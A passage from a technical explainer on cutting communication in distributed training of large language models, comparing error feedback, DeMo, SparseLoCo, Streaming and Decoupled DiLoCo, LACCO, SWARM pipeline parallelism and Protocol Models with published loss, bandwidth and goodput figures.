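The two messages and the final remainder add up to (2.0, 1.2, −0.8, 0.4), the full sum of both updates, so nothing is lost, though some of it arrives late. If the updates stay the same, the worker first sends the third parameter's change in round 4, as a single accumulated value of −1.6.

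Vogels and colleagues credit error feedback to a 2014 paper on speech recognition. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) gives a simple problem on which training with only the signs of the gradient never converges at any step size, and proves that error feedback fixes this. In an image-recognition test by Vogels and colleagues, rank-2 compression with error feedback reached 94.4% accuracy, about the same as no compression. A different rank-2 scheme, designed to be right on average without feedback, reached only 75.9%.

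Two later methods applied error feedback and mixed compression to larger language models. *1-bit Adam* (2021) describes training BERT, an early language model, on up to 256 GPUs with up to 5 times less communication. *CocktailSGD* (2023) combines random selection, top-k and quantisation to cut communication 117-fold for models of up to 20 billion parameters over 500 Mb/s links. Its experiments covered only fine-tuning, which is probably easier than training from scratch because the parameters change less.

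Error feedback does not always guarantee convergence. *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that PowerSGD can fail to converge even with error feedback, and offers a corrected version. *Sign compression for Muon* (Smirnova and Kravatskiy, 2026) shows that error feedback can also fail when workers apply it to the Muon optimiser's output, though it works on the input gradient. In the paper's experiments, compressing the output still gave better results than compressing the gradient, despite lacking the guarantee.

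### Combining compressed updates

Compression can shrink downloads less than uploads. If all workers use the same Q, the average of their P matrices equals the P matrix of the average update, so an ordinary all-reduce works and the traffic per worker stays nearly constant as more join. With top-k, each worker selects different positions, so in the usual scheme each worker downloads every other worker's message. If eight workers each send 32 of every 4,096 values, uploads shrink by a factor of 128 but downloads by only a factor of 16.

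*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines low-rank approximation with quantisation to train a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gb/s links. The paper estimates that, without compression, three clusters training a 100-billion-parameter model would spend 1.2 hours on each exchange after about 8 minutes of computing. The method lowers the rank as training proceeds, on the theory that updates concentrate in fewer directions over time. The paper reports training 357 times faster than with an ordinary all-reduce, with negligible harm to convergence, though part of that speedup comes from computing during the exchange rather than from compression.

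### DeMo: a small message at every step

*DeMo*, short for "decoupled momentum", keeps the step-by-step rhythm of data parallelism and relies on compression alone. In ordinary training with momentum, the workers average their gradients first and then all add the same average to the same running total. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, let each worker keep its own total and share only the most important part of it. At every step, each worker does the following:

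1. It computes its gradient G and updates its own momentum: M ← βM + G.
2. It cuts M into blocks of 64 × 64 values and applies the discrete cosine transform, a standard tool of image compression, which rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns.
3. It sends the k largest coefficients of each block, with their positions.
4. It subtracts all or part of what it sent from M. The rest stays in M and can go out later.
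5. It averages everyone's coefficients, reverses the transform, and moves each parameter by a fixed amount up or down, according to the sign of the result.

M thus also stores the error feedback, which saves memory. Because each wave pattern covers a whole block, even a few coefficients can change all 4,096 parameters in it. Without the subtraction, workers tend to send the same coefficients repeatedly. Subtracting only 20% of the message worked better than subtracting all of it.

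Peng and colleagues trained models of about 300 million and 1.2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With k = 16, the larger model scored 47% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against 43% for data parallelism with AdamW. Each GPU sent 55 MB per step instead of 2,417 MB. It sent 256 times fewer numbers but only 44 times less data, because each number and its position took up more than 90 bits. Better encoding could reduce the data much further.

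These scores overstate DeMo's quality relative to AdamW, which ran with recommended settings rather than thoroughly tuned ones. When Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW thoroughly in shorter runs at 300 million parameters, it reached a lower loss than DeMo in the same number of steps. DeMo still beat DiLoCo at equal compression with eight workers. PowerSGD did about as well as DiLoCo, but only at rank 32. Ranks below 16 did much worse, although rank 4 had been enough for small networks in 2019.

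### SparseLoCo: compressed pseudo-gradients

SparseLoCo combines top-k with infrequent averaging. Each worker k computes its pseudo-gradient Δₖ as in DiLoCo. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, then replace DiLoCo's outer step with these three lines:

sₖ = Q(Top(βeₖ + Δₖ))

eₖ ← βeₖ + Δₖ − sₖ

θ ← θ − η × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

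Here eₖ is the worker's error buffer, which starts at zero, and sₖ is its message. Top keeps the largest values and sets the others to zero, Q quantises the values kept, and η is the outer learning rate. With β = 0.95, old remainders shrink by 5% per round.

The workers select the largest values separately within each block of 64 × 64 parameters. A block has 4,096 (2¹²) positions, so identifying one takes only 12 bits. Selecting by block also lets GPUs that each hold part of the model compress their parts independently.

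The method doesn't use outer momentum, which is surprising given how much it helps DiLoCo. Simply adding top-k to DiLoCo worked badly at high sparsity, with or without error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large values that top-k selects. They argue that the error buffer can replace momentum because it also accumulates updates over many rounds. To test this, they gave each DiLoCo worker its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of the momentum entries after each round. The loss was 2.761, compared with 2.760 for normal DiLoCo and 2.868 without outer momentum.

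Their main comparison used a 512-million-parameter model, 10 billion tokens and eight workers:

| Method | Values sent | Exchanges | Data per exchange | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 100% | 2,445 | 1,020 MB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, H = 15 | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 2.79 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.70 |

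Over the whole run, each SparseLoCo worker in the last row sent 2.8 GB, compared with 84 GB for DiLoCo and about 2,500 GB for data parallelism. SparseLoCo's loss was lower than DiLoCo's and almost equal to data parallelism's. But the batch of 4.2 million tokens is large for such a small model, which probably put data parallelism at a disadvantage.

Quantising each value to 2 bits instead of 32 left the loss at 2.70, but quantising to 1 bit raised it to 4.79. Sending a random 3.12% of values instead of the largest 3.12% raised the loss from 2.70 to 2.98.

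### The compression used for Covenant-72B

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo to train a 72.7-billion-parameter model over the internet. Each worker sent 64 values from every block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position in the block.

- Uncompressed block: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits.
- Compressed block: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits.
- Saving per exchange: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146x.
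- Saving with H = 30, compared with a 32-bit exchange at every step: 146 × 30 ≈ 4,400x.
- One worker's update: 72.7 billion × 896 / 4,096 ≈ 15.9 billion bits, or about 2 GB.

These savings are half as large when measured against 16-bit gradients, which are common in data centres. Positions take up six-sevenths of the message. In theory they need only 7.36 bits each, which would raise the saving per exchange to about 219x. Lidin and colleagues found that encodings close to this limit slowed the system too much, but Sarfi and colleagues report getting close to it at similar settings with negligible delay.

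A home connection can upload the compressed 2 GB update in about four and a half minutes, while the uncompressed update would take nearly 11 hours. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 with the same settings would need about seven months of uploading in total. Downloads are the larger burden, because with 20 workers, the maximum in this run, each has to fetch 19 updates, or 38 GB, per round.

The published timing does not fit these sizes. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, with each machine limited to 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. At those speeds, the upload alone would take 145 seconds, and the downloads about ten minutes. The numbers would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, or if they applied to each of a machine's eight GPUs. Either would mean the connections were about eight times faster than stated.

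### Low-rank training with infrequent averaging

Low-rank methods have also been used with infrequent averaging. In LoRDO (Jovanović, Iacob and colleagues, *Lordo*, 2026), each worker keeps the optimiser's running averages in only r directions per matrix. These directions are hard to choose. If each worker chooses its own, it relies on a small, noisy batch, and the workers' directions do not match. If all workers derive them from the averaged pseudo-gradient, no new directions can enter, because a pseudo-gradient built from r directions contains only those directions. LoRDO uses the shared directions but adds some of the full gradient to each local step, which lets new ones in.

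They tested it at 720 million parameters, with four workers, H = 32 and r = 256:

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism, full rank | 9.85 |
| Averaging every 32 steps, full rank | 9.98 |
| Data parallelism, low rank | 10.34 |
| LoRDO | 10.41 |

LoRDO nearly matches low-rank data parallelism with about 10 times less communication. It communicates about 25 times less than full-rank data parallelism, but DiLoCo communicates 32 times less with the same interval and no compression. LoRDO's added gradient makes the pseudo-gradient full-rank again, so the workers have to send it at full size, along with their shared directions and running averages. LoRDO is therefore mainly useful for saving memory and making it practical to synchronise the optimiser's averages. On a slow link, SparseLoCo saves far more communication.

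### Whether the losses add up

Compression and infrequent averaging each raise the loss a little. If the two effects were independent, a developer could push both far and simply add the costs. Sarfi and colleagues varied both at 512 million parameters with eight workers, where data parallelism reached 2.69:

| Values sent | H = 15 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78% | 2.79 | 2.97 | 3.09 |
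| 1.56% | 2.74 | 2.89 | 3.02 |
| 3.12% | 2.70 | 2.83 | 2.96 |
| 6.25% | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| 12.5% | 2.76 | 2.78 | 2.85 |
| 25% | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.82 |
| 100% (DiLoCo) | 2.76 | 2.81 | 2.87 |

Sending fewer values and lengthening the interval together raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. At H = 15, cutting the share of values sent from 3.12% to 0.78% raises the loss by 0.09. Lengthening the interval to H = 100 raises it by 0.12 if the share can increase to its best value, 25%. Adding the two increases would give a loss of 2.91, but the measured loss with both changes is 3.09.

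The best share of values to send also rises with H, which cancels much of the saving from synchronising less often. Sending 25% every 100 steps takes slightly more values per step than sending 3.12% every 15 steps, and the loss is higher. At roughly equal traffic, shorter intervals give lower loss: 2.79 for 0.78% at H = 15, 2.83 for 3.12% at H = 50, and 2.94 for 6.25% at H = 100. A developer with a fixed amount of bandwidth should therefore probably send a small share of the values and synchronise fairly often.

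However, these runs were short, which exaggerates the problem. With 2,445 steps and H = 100, there are only 24 exchanges, so a worker that sends 0.78% of its values each time can send values for at most 19% of the parameters before training ends. Covenant-72B had about 5,000 exchanges, so its workers had many more chances to send the remainders.

LoRDO also suggests that infrequent averaging combines well with mild compression but not with extreme compression. At 720 million parameters and a fairly high rank, infrequent averaging raised perplexity by less than 1%, no more than it did without compression. But in 16-million-parameter models, long intervals between averaging did much more harm at rank 8 than at rank 128, and some runs nearly diverged.

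The gap in loss between SparseLoCo and data parallelism also seems to shrink as models grow. With 16 workers, H = 50 and 6.25% of values sent, it was 0.13 at 512 million parameters and 0.02 at 2 billion. By the conversion used for DiLoCo, the first gap corresponds to a factor of about 2.6 in compute and the second to about 1.2. These factors are rough because the published losses have only two decimals.

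### What has been tried at scale

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those that developers now train over the internet:

| Method | Largest side-by-side test against data parallelism | Largest model trained |
|---|---|---|
| SparseLoCo | 2 billion | 72.7 billion (Covenant-72B) |
| DeMo | 1.2 billion | 40 billion (Consilience) |
| LoRDO | 720 million | 720 million |

The large runs show that the methods work at that size without training breaking down. The loss in quality is unknown, because nobody trained the same model in a data centre on the same data for comparison. Sarfi and colleagues say that such a comparison would cost too much.

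The controlled tests closest to Covenant-72B's settings used 512-million-parameter models and 16 workers, and also sent 1.56% of values. Their loss was higher than with data parallelism by 0.07 at H = 15 and by 0.23 at H = 50, equivalent to 1.7 and 5.3 times the compute. Covenant-72B used H = 30, and its longer training and larger model should both have reduced the penalty.

Mixture-of-experts models have been tested even less. Sarfi and colleagues trained one with 645 million parameters, 273 million of them active for each token. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.741 while sending 3.12% of values, compared with 2.739 for data parallelism and 2.803 for DiLoCo. This is encouraging for models like DeepSeek-V3, which is about a thousand times larger than the model tested.

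## Communicating while computing, and carrying on when machines fail

Averaging less often cuts the total traffic of a run, but the remaining traffic comes in bursts. In DiLoCo, the link is idle for most of each round, then carries updates for the whole model at once while the workers wait.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each step takes 4.9 seconds, and each round has H = 100 steps. One round is then 490 seconds of computing, and an update at 16 bits per parameter is 1.6 trillion bits. If the workers spend as long waiting for the transfer as they do computing, they need a link of about 3.3 Gb/s. To compute 95% of the time, they have to finish the transfer in 26 seconds, which takes 62 Gb/s. If the transfer could run in the background for the entire round, 3.3 Gb/s would be enough for the workers to compute without waiting.

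### Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, came close to this by sending the model in pieces while training continues. They divide it into fragments of three layers each, so a 24-layer model has eight fragments and each transfer is an eighth of the size. Each fragment still synchronises once every H steps, but at a different time from the others. They also send only 4 bits per parameter.

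For each fragment, let θ be the shared version from its last synchronisation and θₖ the current version on worker k. With a delay of τ steps, the update works as follows:

1. When the fragment's turn comes, each worker sends its pseudo-gradient, Δₖ = θ − θₖ.
2. The worker takes τ more inner steps on the whole model while the transfer runs.
3. When the average of all the Δₖ arrives, the worker applies DiLoCo's usual outer step to θ.
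4. It merges the new θ into its own version: θₖ ← αθₖ + (1 − α)θ.

The worker discards its local updates to this fragment from the delay if α = 0, and ignores the other workers if α = 1. In the earlier one-parameter example, worker A moved from 10 to 8.48 and the outer step gave 8.23. If that result arrived two steps late, A would have reached 7.25. It would then continue from 7.74 with α = 0.5, or go back to 8.23 with α = 0.

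With two fragments, H = 100 and τ = 5, the timeline is:

| Step | Fragment 1 | Fragment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Workers send updates | Trains normally |
| 105 | Workers merge the result | Trains normally |
| 150 | Trains normally | Workers send updates |
| 155 | Trains normally | Workers merge the result |
| 200 | Workers send updates | Trains normally |

Douillard and colleagues simulated how much bandwidth each change saves. For a 100-billion-parameter model with H = 100, these are the link speeds that workers need to spend a given share of their time computing:

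| Method | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 184 Gb/s | 391 Gb/s | 472 Gb/s |
| DiLoCo | 3.0 Gb/s | 49 Gb/s | 184 Gb/s |
| With fragments | 2.4 Gb/s | 11 Gb/s | 19 Gb/s |
| With fragments and overlap | 1.7 Gb/s | 5.2 Gb/s | 5.2 Gb/s |
| With fragments, overlap and 4-bit numbers | 0.5 Gb/s | 1.1 Gb/s | 1.4 Gb/s |

In these simulations, the full method at 95% needs 2.0 Gb/s for a model with 1 billion parameters but only 1.1 Gb/s for one with 100 billion, because the larger model has more fragments and its steps take longer. Adding chips to shorten the steps would offset some of that reduction. DeepSeek-V3, whose inactive experts add traffic but no computing time, needs about 4 Gb/s in simulation, compared with 1,000 Gb/s for data parallelism. That suits links between data centres, but it is still about 67 times the upload speed of a home connection.

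### What lateness costs

In tests on models with 500 million parameters, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. By the conversion used earlier for DiLoCo, that is equivalent to about 4% more compute. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays saved little more time in their simulation. Training also tolerated workers of unequal speed, with one worker receiving its results up to five steps late and the other only one step late.

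In Streaming DiLoCo, sending each value of the update in 4 bits instead of 32 had no visible effect on the loss. Setting part of the update to zero gave significantly worse results, but Streaming DiLoCo lacks the kind of error buffer that makes this work in SparseLoCo.

With two workers, a one-step delay and H = 100, the complete Streaming DiLoCo method reached a loss of 3.56 at 35 million parameters, compared with 3.51 for data parallelism. At 4 billion parameters, the losses were 2.26 and 2.25. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached 2.45 with either method, but data parallelism exchanged 4,418 terabytes and Streaming DiLoCo only 11. With four workers and a batch twice as large, Streaming DiLoCo reached 2.47.

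The method is less convincing on consumer connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) tested only the overlap, without fragments or 4-bit numbers, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight workers. Training diverged within about 900 steps with DiLoCo's usual settings, and within about 500 with those recommended for Streaming DiLoCo. The overlap also saved almost no time. At 200 Mb/s, a full exchange takes about as long as 89 training steps, so overlapping it with five steps only raised the share of time spent computing from 53% to 54%.

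This did not test the full method. With eight fragments, each transfer would take about 11 steps, and 4-bit numbers would reduce that to below five. But the divergence suggests that fragments are important for stability as well as bandwidth, probably because they let each merge change only a small part of the model.

### Hiding a whole round of communication

Without strong compression, a transfer over a slow link can take most of a round. The simplest way to keep computing during the transfer is to apply each average one full round late, a method called Delayed DiLoCo. Eager DiLoCo improves on this by replacing each worker's own share of the old average with its latest pseudo-gradient, but this makes the workers' models drift apart.

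Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, avoid both problems by keeping two versions of the model, a main one and a lookahead:

1. All workers train for H steps from the main model, while the average of their previous lookahead updates is on its way.
2. They apply that average to the main model, which gives a new lookahead.
3. They train for H steps from the lookahead, while the average of their updates from the main model is on its way.
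4. They apply the mean of the two averages to the main model.

Half of each update to the main model therefore comes from the exact version being updated, and the other half from a prediction of that version. Every worker applies the same update, so the copies stay consistent. The table below gives the losses at 500 million parameters, with four workers and H = 30. The last column again uses the conversion for DiLoCo.

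| Method | Loss | Compute needed to match DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, workers wait | 2.557 | 1x |
| LACCO | 2.561 | 1.03x |
| Eager DiLoCo | 2.576 | 1.16x |
| Delayed DiLoCo | 2.675 | 2.5x |

On real hardware, LACCO made this training 1.89 times faster than DiLoCo at 0.5 Gb/s, 1.44 times at 1 Gb/s and 1.07 times at 5 Gb/s. A 3% penalty is worth accepting for the first two speedups. Delayed DiLoCo would lose more than it gained at any of these speeds.

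LACCO must store a second set of optimiser states, though most of it can go in the host computer's cheaper memory. It also does worse with long intervals, which slow links require. At 134 million parameters and H = 75, its loss was 3.103 against DiLoCo's 3.016, a gap equivalent to about a 1.8-fold difference in compute.

In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, each worker applies its own outer step at the end of a round and immediately starts the next round from the resulting model. The workers average these models in the background, and each worker applies its next update to that average. No update is late, but the workers start each round from slightly different models.

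On a simulated 200 Mb/s link, this method raised the share of time spent computing from 53% to 100% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 30 billion tokens, its perplexity was 15.91, compared with 15.52 for DiLoCo and 14.85 for data parallelism. Matching DiLoCo's perplexity would take about 1.2 times the compute, but the workers do 1.9 times as much computation per hour, so the method is still faster overall. At 100 Mb/s, the transfer takes longer than a round of 100 steps, and the workers compute only 56% of the time.

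The advantage over DiLoCo also shrinks with more workers. With 16 workers, the same total batch and 10 billion tokens, making up the extra loss would have taken about 1.6 times the compute, but the workers computed only 1.5 times as much per hour. Doubling the batch restored the advantage.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

All the methods described so far require workers to synchronize, so if one is slow or fails, the others eventually have to wait for it. However, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues found in simulations with 5% link failures that averaging between pairs of workers copes better than a single exchange among all of them.

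A team at Google removed the common step in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Each worker, or "learner" in the team's terms, is a cluster that trains its own copy of the model at its own speed. A central synchroniser keeps the shared model and the outer momentum. The main experiments divide the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size and set H to 24, so one fragment is due at every step:

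1. **Reporting.** After each inner step, a worker tells the synchroniser how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. It then carries on training.
2. **Quorum.** When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits until at least K workers have reported. The main experiments use K = 1, so a single working cluster is enough to continue.
3. **Grace window.** The synchroniser then waits a little longer for others, but only as long as this delays nobody. A result may arrive two steps late. If a step takes 5 seconds, that leaves 10 seconds. If the quorum took 3 seconds and the exchange needs 4, there are 3 seconds of slack, and the synchroniser can use part of them.
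4. **Merging.** It collects the fragment from every worker that reported in time and combines the updates with the weights below.
5. **Returning.** It applies the outer step and sends the new fragment out. Each worker overwrites its own version and continues.

The weight of a worker's update is:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose worker A has taken 24 steps of 1 million tokens each since the last exchange. Worker B has taken 12 such steps, and worker C has taken 24 steps of half a million tokens because some of its chips have failed. Their weights are in the ratio 24:12:6, so A supplies 57% of the average, B 29% and C 14%. B and C have processed the same number of tokens, but B's larger batches gave more accurate gradients, so its update counts for twice as much.

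Updates from different workers partly cancel in a plain average, so the synchroniser averages their lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 workers and a 2-billion-parameter model, this change alone raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5, and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

If a worker disappears, the synchroniser gives it a weight of zero. After a short interruption, the worker resumes with slightly outdated parameters, and the regular exchanges bring it up to date. After a long interruption, it copies the model and optimiser state from a healthy worker and stores any fragments that arrive while it copies.

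That copy contains three numbers per parameter and must arrive within 24 steps, or the rest of the system has to wait. This is manageable between data centres, but uploading the copy for a 5-billion-parameter model, at 16 bits per number, would take more than an hour over a 60 Mb/s home connection. The run also depends on the synchroniser, so the team places it on machines without AI chips, which fail less often. Ordinary saved checkpoints remain the fallback.

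### Goodput with millions of simulated chips

The team modelled goodput, the share of cluster time that goes into useful training, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, that is one failure every 13 seconds.

Training systems usually handle chip failures with elastic data parallelism. When a chip fails, the system briefly pauses training, drops the group of chips that includes it, and resumes with the rest. Each such change interrupts the whole cluster, whereas in Decoupled DiLoCo it interrupts only one worker.

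| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One elastic worker | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 4 workers | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 workers | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 workers | 99% | 93% | 86% |

At 2.4 million chips, 16 workers do just over twice as much useful work as one. As a rule of thumb, M workers achieve the goodput of a single worker with 1/M as many chips. Google's announcement gives 88% goodput for Decoupled DiLoCo. The 27% that Douillard gives there for data parallelism is for the non-elastic version, so the elastic version's 58% is a fairer comparison.

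Nobody has run this system on millions of chips. The real experiments used thousands and followed a schedule of failures that the simulator generated for a much larger cluster. Whenever a group of simulated chips failed, the real worker reduced its batch in proportion. The experiments therefore measured how failures affect the trained model, but the goodput figures depend on the assumed failure rate and repair times. The simulator draws chip failures at random, so it does not cover a power cut or a broken cable that takes out many chips at once.

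### Quality with slow and missing workers

The team trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, using eight workers and a mixture of text and images. It also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters on 170 billion tokens. Average benchmark scores were:

| Model and method | Simulated failures | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, data parallelism | None | 70.1 | 58.7 |
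| Dense, Decoupled DiLoCo | None | 69.8 | 58.8 |
| Dense, Decoupled DiLoCo | As with 1.2 million chips | 69.8 | 58.6 |
| Mixture of experts, data parallelism | None | 68.4 | 54.9 |
| Mixture of experts, Decoupled DiLoCo | None | 67.9 | 55.1 |
| Mixture of experts, Decoupled DiLoCo | As with 1.2 million chips | 68.4 | 54.3 |

The mixture-of-experts result is a welcome surprise, because each worker can balance the load between experts only on its own data.

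Results were more mixed in shorter runs, which trained dense models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on 26 to 141 billion tokens. Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9 points lower than data parallelism on image tasks. On text tasks, it scored 0.7 points lower at the smallest size and slightly higher at the other two. More training seems to help, since the 2-billion-parameter model scored higher with Decoupled DiLoCo on both kinds of task after 1.3 trillion tokens.

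Small differences in these scores mean little. After identical fine-tuning, the 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher than the one trained with data parallelism on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8), but lower on a test of general knowledge (18.6 against 21.4).

The best goodput and the best quality come from different settings, so results with more workers deserve more attention. The 86% goodput requires 16 workers, while most of the quality tests used eight. Only one set of experiments varied the number of workers, using a 2-billion-parameter model with failures like those on 2.4 million chips. Going from 8 to 16 workers lowered the text score from 54.6 to 53.4 and the image score from 37.3 to 34.3. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce this drop in quality.

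The drawback of leaving workers out is clearest in a test on mixed hardware. Four workers used one generation of Google's chips and four used another, and the slowest were 18% slower than the fastest even before the team varied their speeds further.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 workers | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 worker | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
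| 1 worker | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With a quorum of one and no grace window, the synchroniser usually merged the update of a single worker, and quality fell sharply. A short grace window recovered nearly all of the lost quality without adding any time. But the window only works if there is slack, and a link so slow that the exchange takes the full two steps leaves no time for it.

Compression has a limit here too. With simulated failures, 4-bit updates raised the loss by 0.09% compared with 16-bit updates, but 2-bit updates raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo can use 2-bit updates because of its error buffer.

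Since workers can join and leave during training, a run can also use chips that are free for only part of the day. The team started with four workers and added up to twelve more at intervals, keeping the total compute fixed. Training time fell to 62% of the original, compared with 80% for elastic data parallelism with the same extra chips. Benchmark scores hardly changed.

### A run across four regions

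Google trained the 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2–5 Gb/s with eight workers: three in the western United States, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Training ran at about the same speed as with all eight in a single data centre, because each exchange between workers fitted within one computing step.

Data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The Decoupled DiLoCo team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since an operator planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The published comparison covers speed but not model quality.

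The links were more than fast enough. In the team's simulation, a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres with one-second steps needs 3.3 Gb/s to spend 95% of the time computing with 16-bit updates, or 0.84 Gb/s with 4-bit updates. With five-second steps, 4-bit updates need only 0.17 Gb/s. But every worker must still hold and exchange the complete model, which is far easier for a cluster in a data centre than for a single home computer.

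## Dividing one model or one job between distant machines

Training with AdamW requires storing at least four numbers per parameter: the parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's two running averages. At 16 bits each, these take 8 bytes per parameter, and systems that store some of them at 32 bits need more. A consumer graphics card with 24 GB can therefore train at most about 3 billion parameters by itself, whereas Covenant-72B needs about 580 GB. Infrequent averaging and compression reduce traffic but not memory, so they do not help small machines join large runs.

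With offloading, a card keeps the model in the computer's main memory and loads one layer at a time, but each machine must still exchange updates for the whole model. The alternative is to give each machine only part of the model. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, a position piece from Pluralis Research, puts one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 2 GB, counting only the parameters. With gradients and running averages, the layer takes about 8 GB, which still fits on a consumer card.

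### Pipeline parallelism

In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds one or more consecutive layers, called a stage. During the forward pass, a machine applies its layers to its input and sends the results, called activations, to the next stage. The activations for each token are a list of numbers whose length equals the model's width. During the backward pass, each machine sends the previous stage a gradient of the same size for the activations it received.

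To keep all stages busy, the system cuts each batch into microbatches and feeds them in one after another. Some machines still sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With 4 stages and 12 microbatches, each pass takes 15 time slots and each machine works in 12 of them, or 80% of the time.

Unlike in data parallelism, the traffic grows with the number of tokens rather than the number of parameters, so a larger batch does not reduce the load on the link.

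### The square-cube argument

Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues argued in *SWARM Parallelism* (2023) that this traffic matters less as models grow. In a model of width d, each token's activations contain d numbers, so communication grows in proportion to d. The matrices in a layer have sizes proportional to d², so computation grows in proportion to d². The name "square-cube law" comes from a simplified version in which the batch also has d rows, so communication grows with d² and computation with d³.

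A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, so by the 6ND rule it needs 72d² operations per token. A machine in the middle of the pipeline uploads d activations to the next stage and d gradients to the previous one, or 32d bits at 16 bits per number. Suppose each machine holds one layer and computes at 50 trillion operations per second:

| | Width 4,096 | Width 12,288 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layer | 201 million | 1.81 billion |
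| Operations per token | 1.2 billion | 10.9 billion |
| Computing time per token | 24 microseconds | 217 microseconds |
| Upload per token | 131,072 bits | 393,216 bits |
| Upload speed needed | 5.4 Gb/s | 1.8 Gb/s |

Tripling the width cuts the required link speed to a third, but the wide layer takes nine times as much memory. A machine with that much memory could instead hold nine of the narrow layers, and would then need only 0.6 Gb/s. The argument therefore supports using machines that hold more parameters. If memory per machine stays fixed, a wider model needs a faster link.

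In tests at 500 Mb/s with one layer per server, Ryabinin and colleagues found that GPUs were busy 32% of the time at width 4,096 and 82% at width 12,288, the width of GPT-3. Adding a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds lowered these figures to 15% and 60%.

### Delays and failures in a pipeline

Delay adds up along a pipeline. With 32 stages, each microbatch makes 31 crossings forward and 31 back. If each crossing takes 50 milliseconds, the microbatch spends 3.1 seconds in transit. The machines can work on other microbatches during that time if enough are waiting, so SWARM gives each machine queues for incoming and outgoing data.

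Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with four layers of width 4,096 on 16 workers. Adding a delay of about 100 milliseconds lengthened the time per batch from 44 to 48 minutes with SWARM, and from 40 to 109 minutes with GPipe, a conventional pipeline system. Offloading was faster than either, at 34 minutes. But at width 12,288, offloading took 273 minutes, while SWARM took 187 even with the delay.

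Failures are more serious, because one missing stage stops the whole chain. If each machine is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 32 stages with one machine each is complete only 19% of the time. With two machines per stage, all 32 stages have at least one machine online at once 92% of the time, and with three, 99.6%.

SWARM uses this kind of redundancy, and the extra machines also do useful work. Several machines hold each stage, and the software picks a route for every microbatch, favouring faster machines. If a machine does not respond, the software sends the microbatch to another with the same layers. New machines download their stage's current state from their peers, and every five minutes machines can move from the least busy stage to the busiest. Machines in the same stage average their gradients, so each exchanges gradients only for its own layers.

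In a simulation based on 32 hours of real joins and departures, moving machines between stages achieved 96% of the best possible throughput, compared with 83% without it. By the last hour, the figures were 89% and 45%.

The largest SWARM run used 400 cheap cloud GPUs that the provider could withdraw at any time. Over about four weeks, the loss fell much as it did in a data-parallel run on 128 faster GPUs. However, the model's design made the task easier because all 16 layers in a stage shared one set of parameters, so a model with 1 billion parameters needed as much computing as one with 13 billion. In a separate speed test, the pipeline reached 92% of its ideal speed with shared layers but only 46% with ordinary ones, even though it sent activations in 8 bits.

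### Protocol Models

Stronger compression of activations is risky, because an error in one layer's output affects every layer after it. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with depth. In its tests, training failed to converge when either top-k or low-rank compression cut traffic by a factor of 100.

Pluralis's own method, Protocol Models, instead restricts the model so that compression causes no error. It relies on each layer adding its output to its input. The activations at any depth are therefore the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus everything the layers have added so far. Two matrices in each layer determine what it can add. If the rows of all these matrices are combinations of the same k directions, k numbers fully describe the total that the layers have added.

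Take a model of width 3 with a single permitted direction, u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). A token has the embedding (1, 2, 3), and the first two layers add 5u and −2u:

- The activations are (1, 2, 3) + 3u = (2.8, 2, 5.4).
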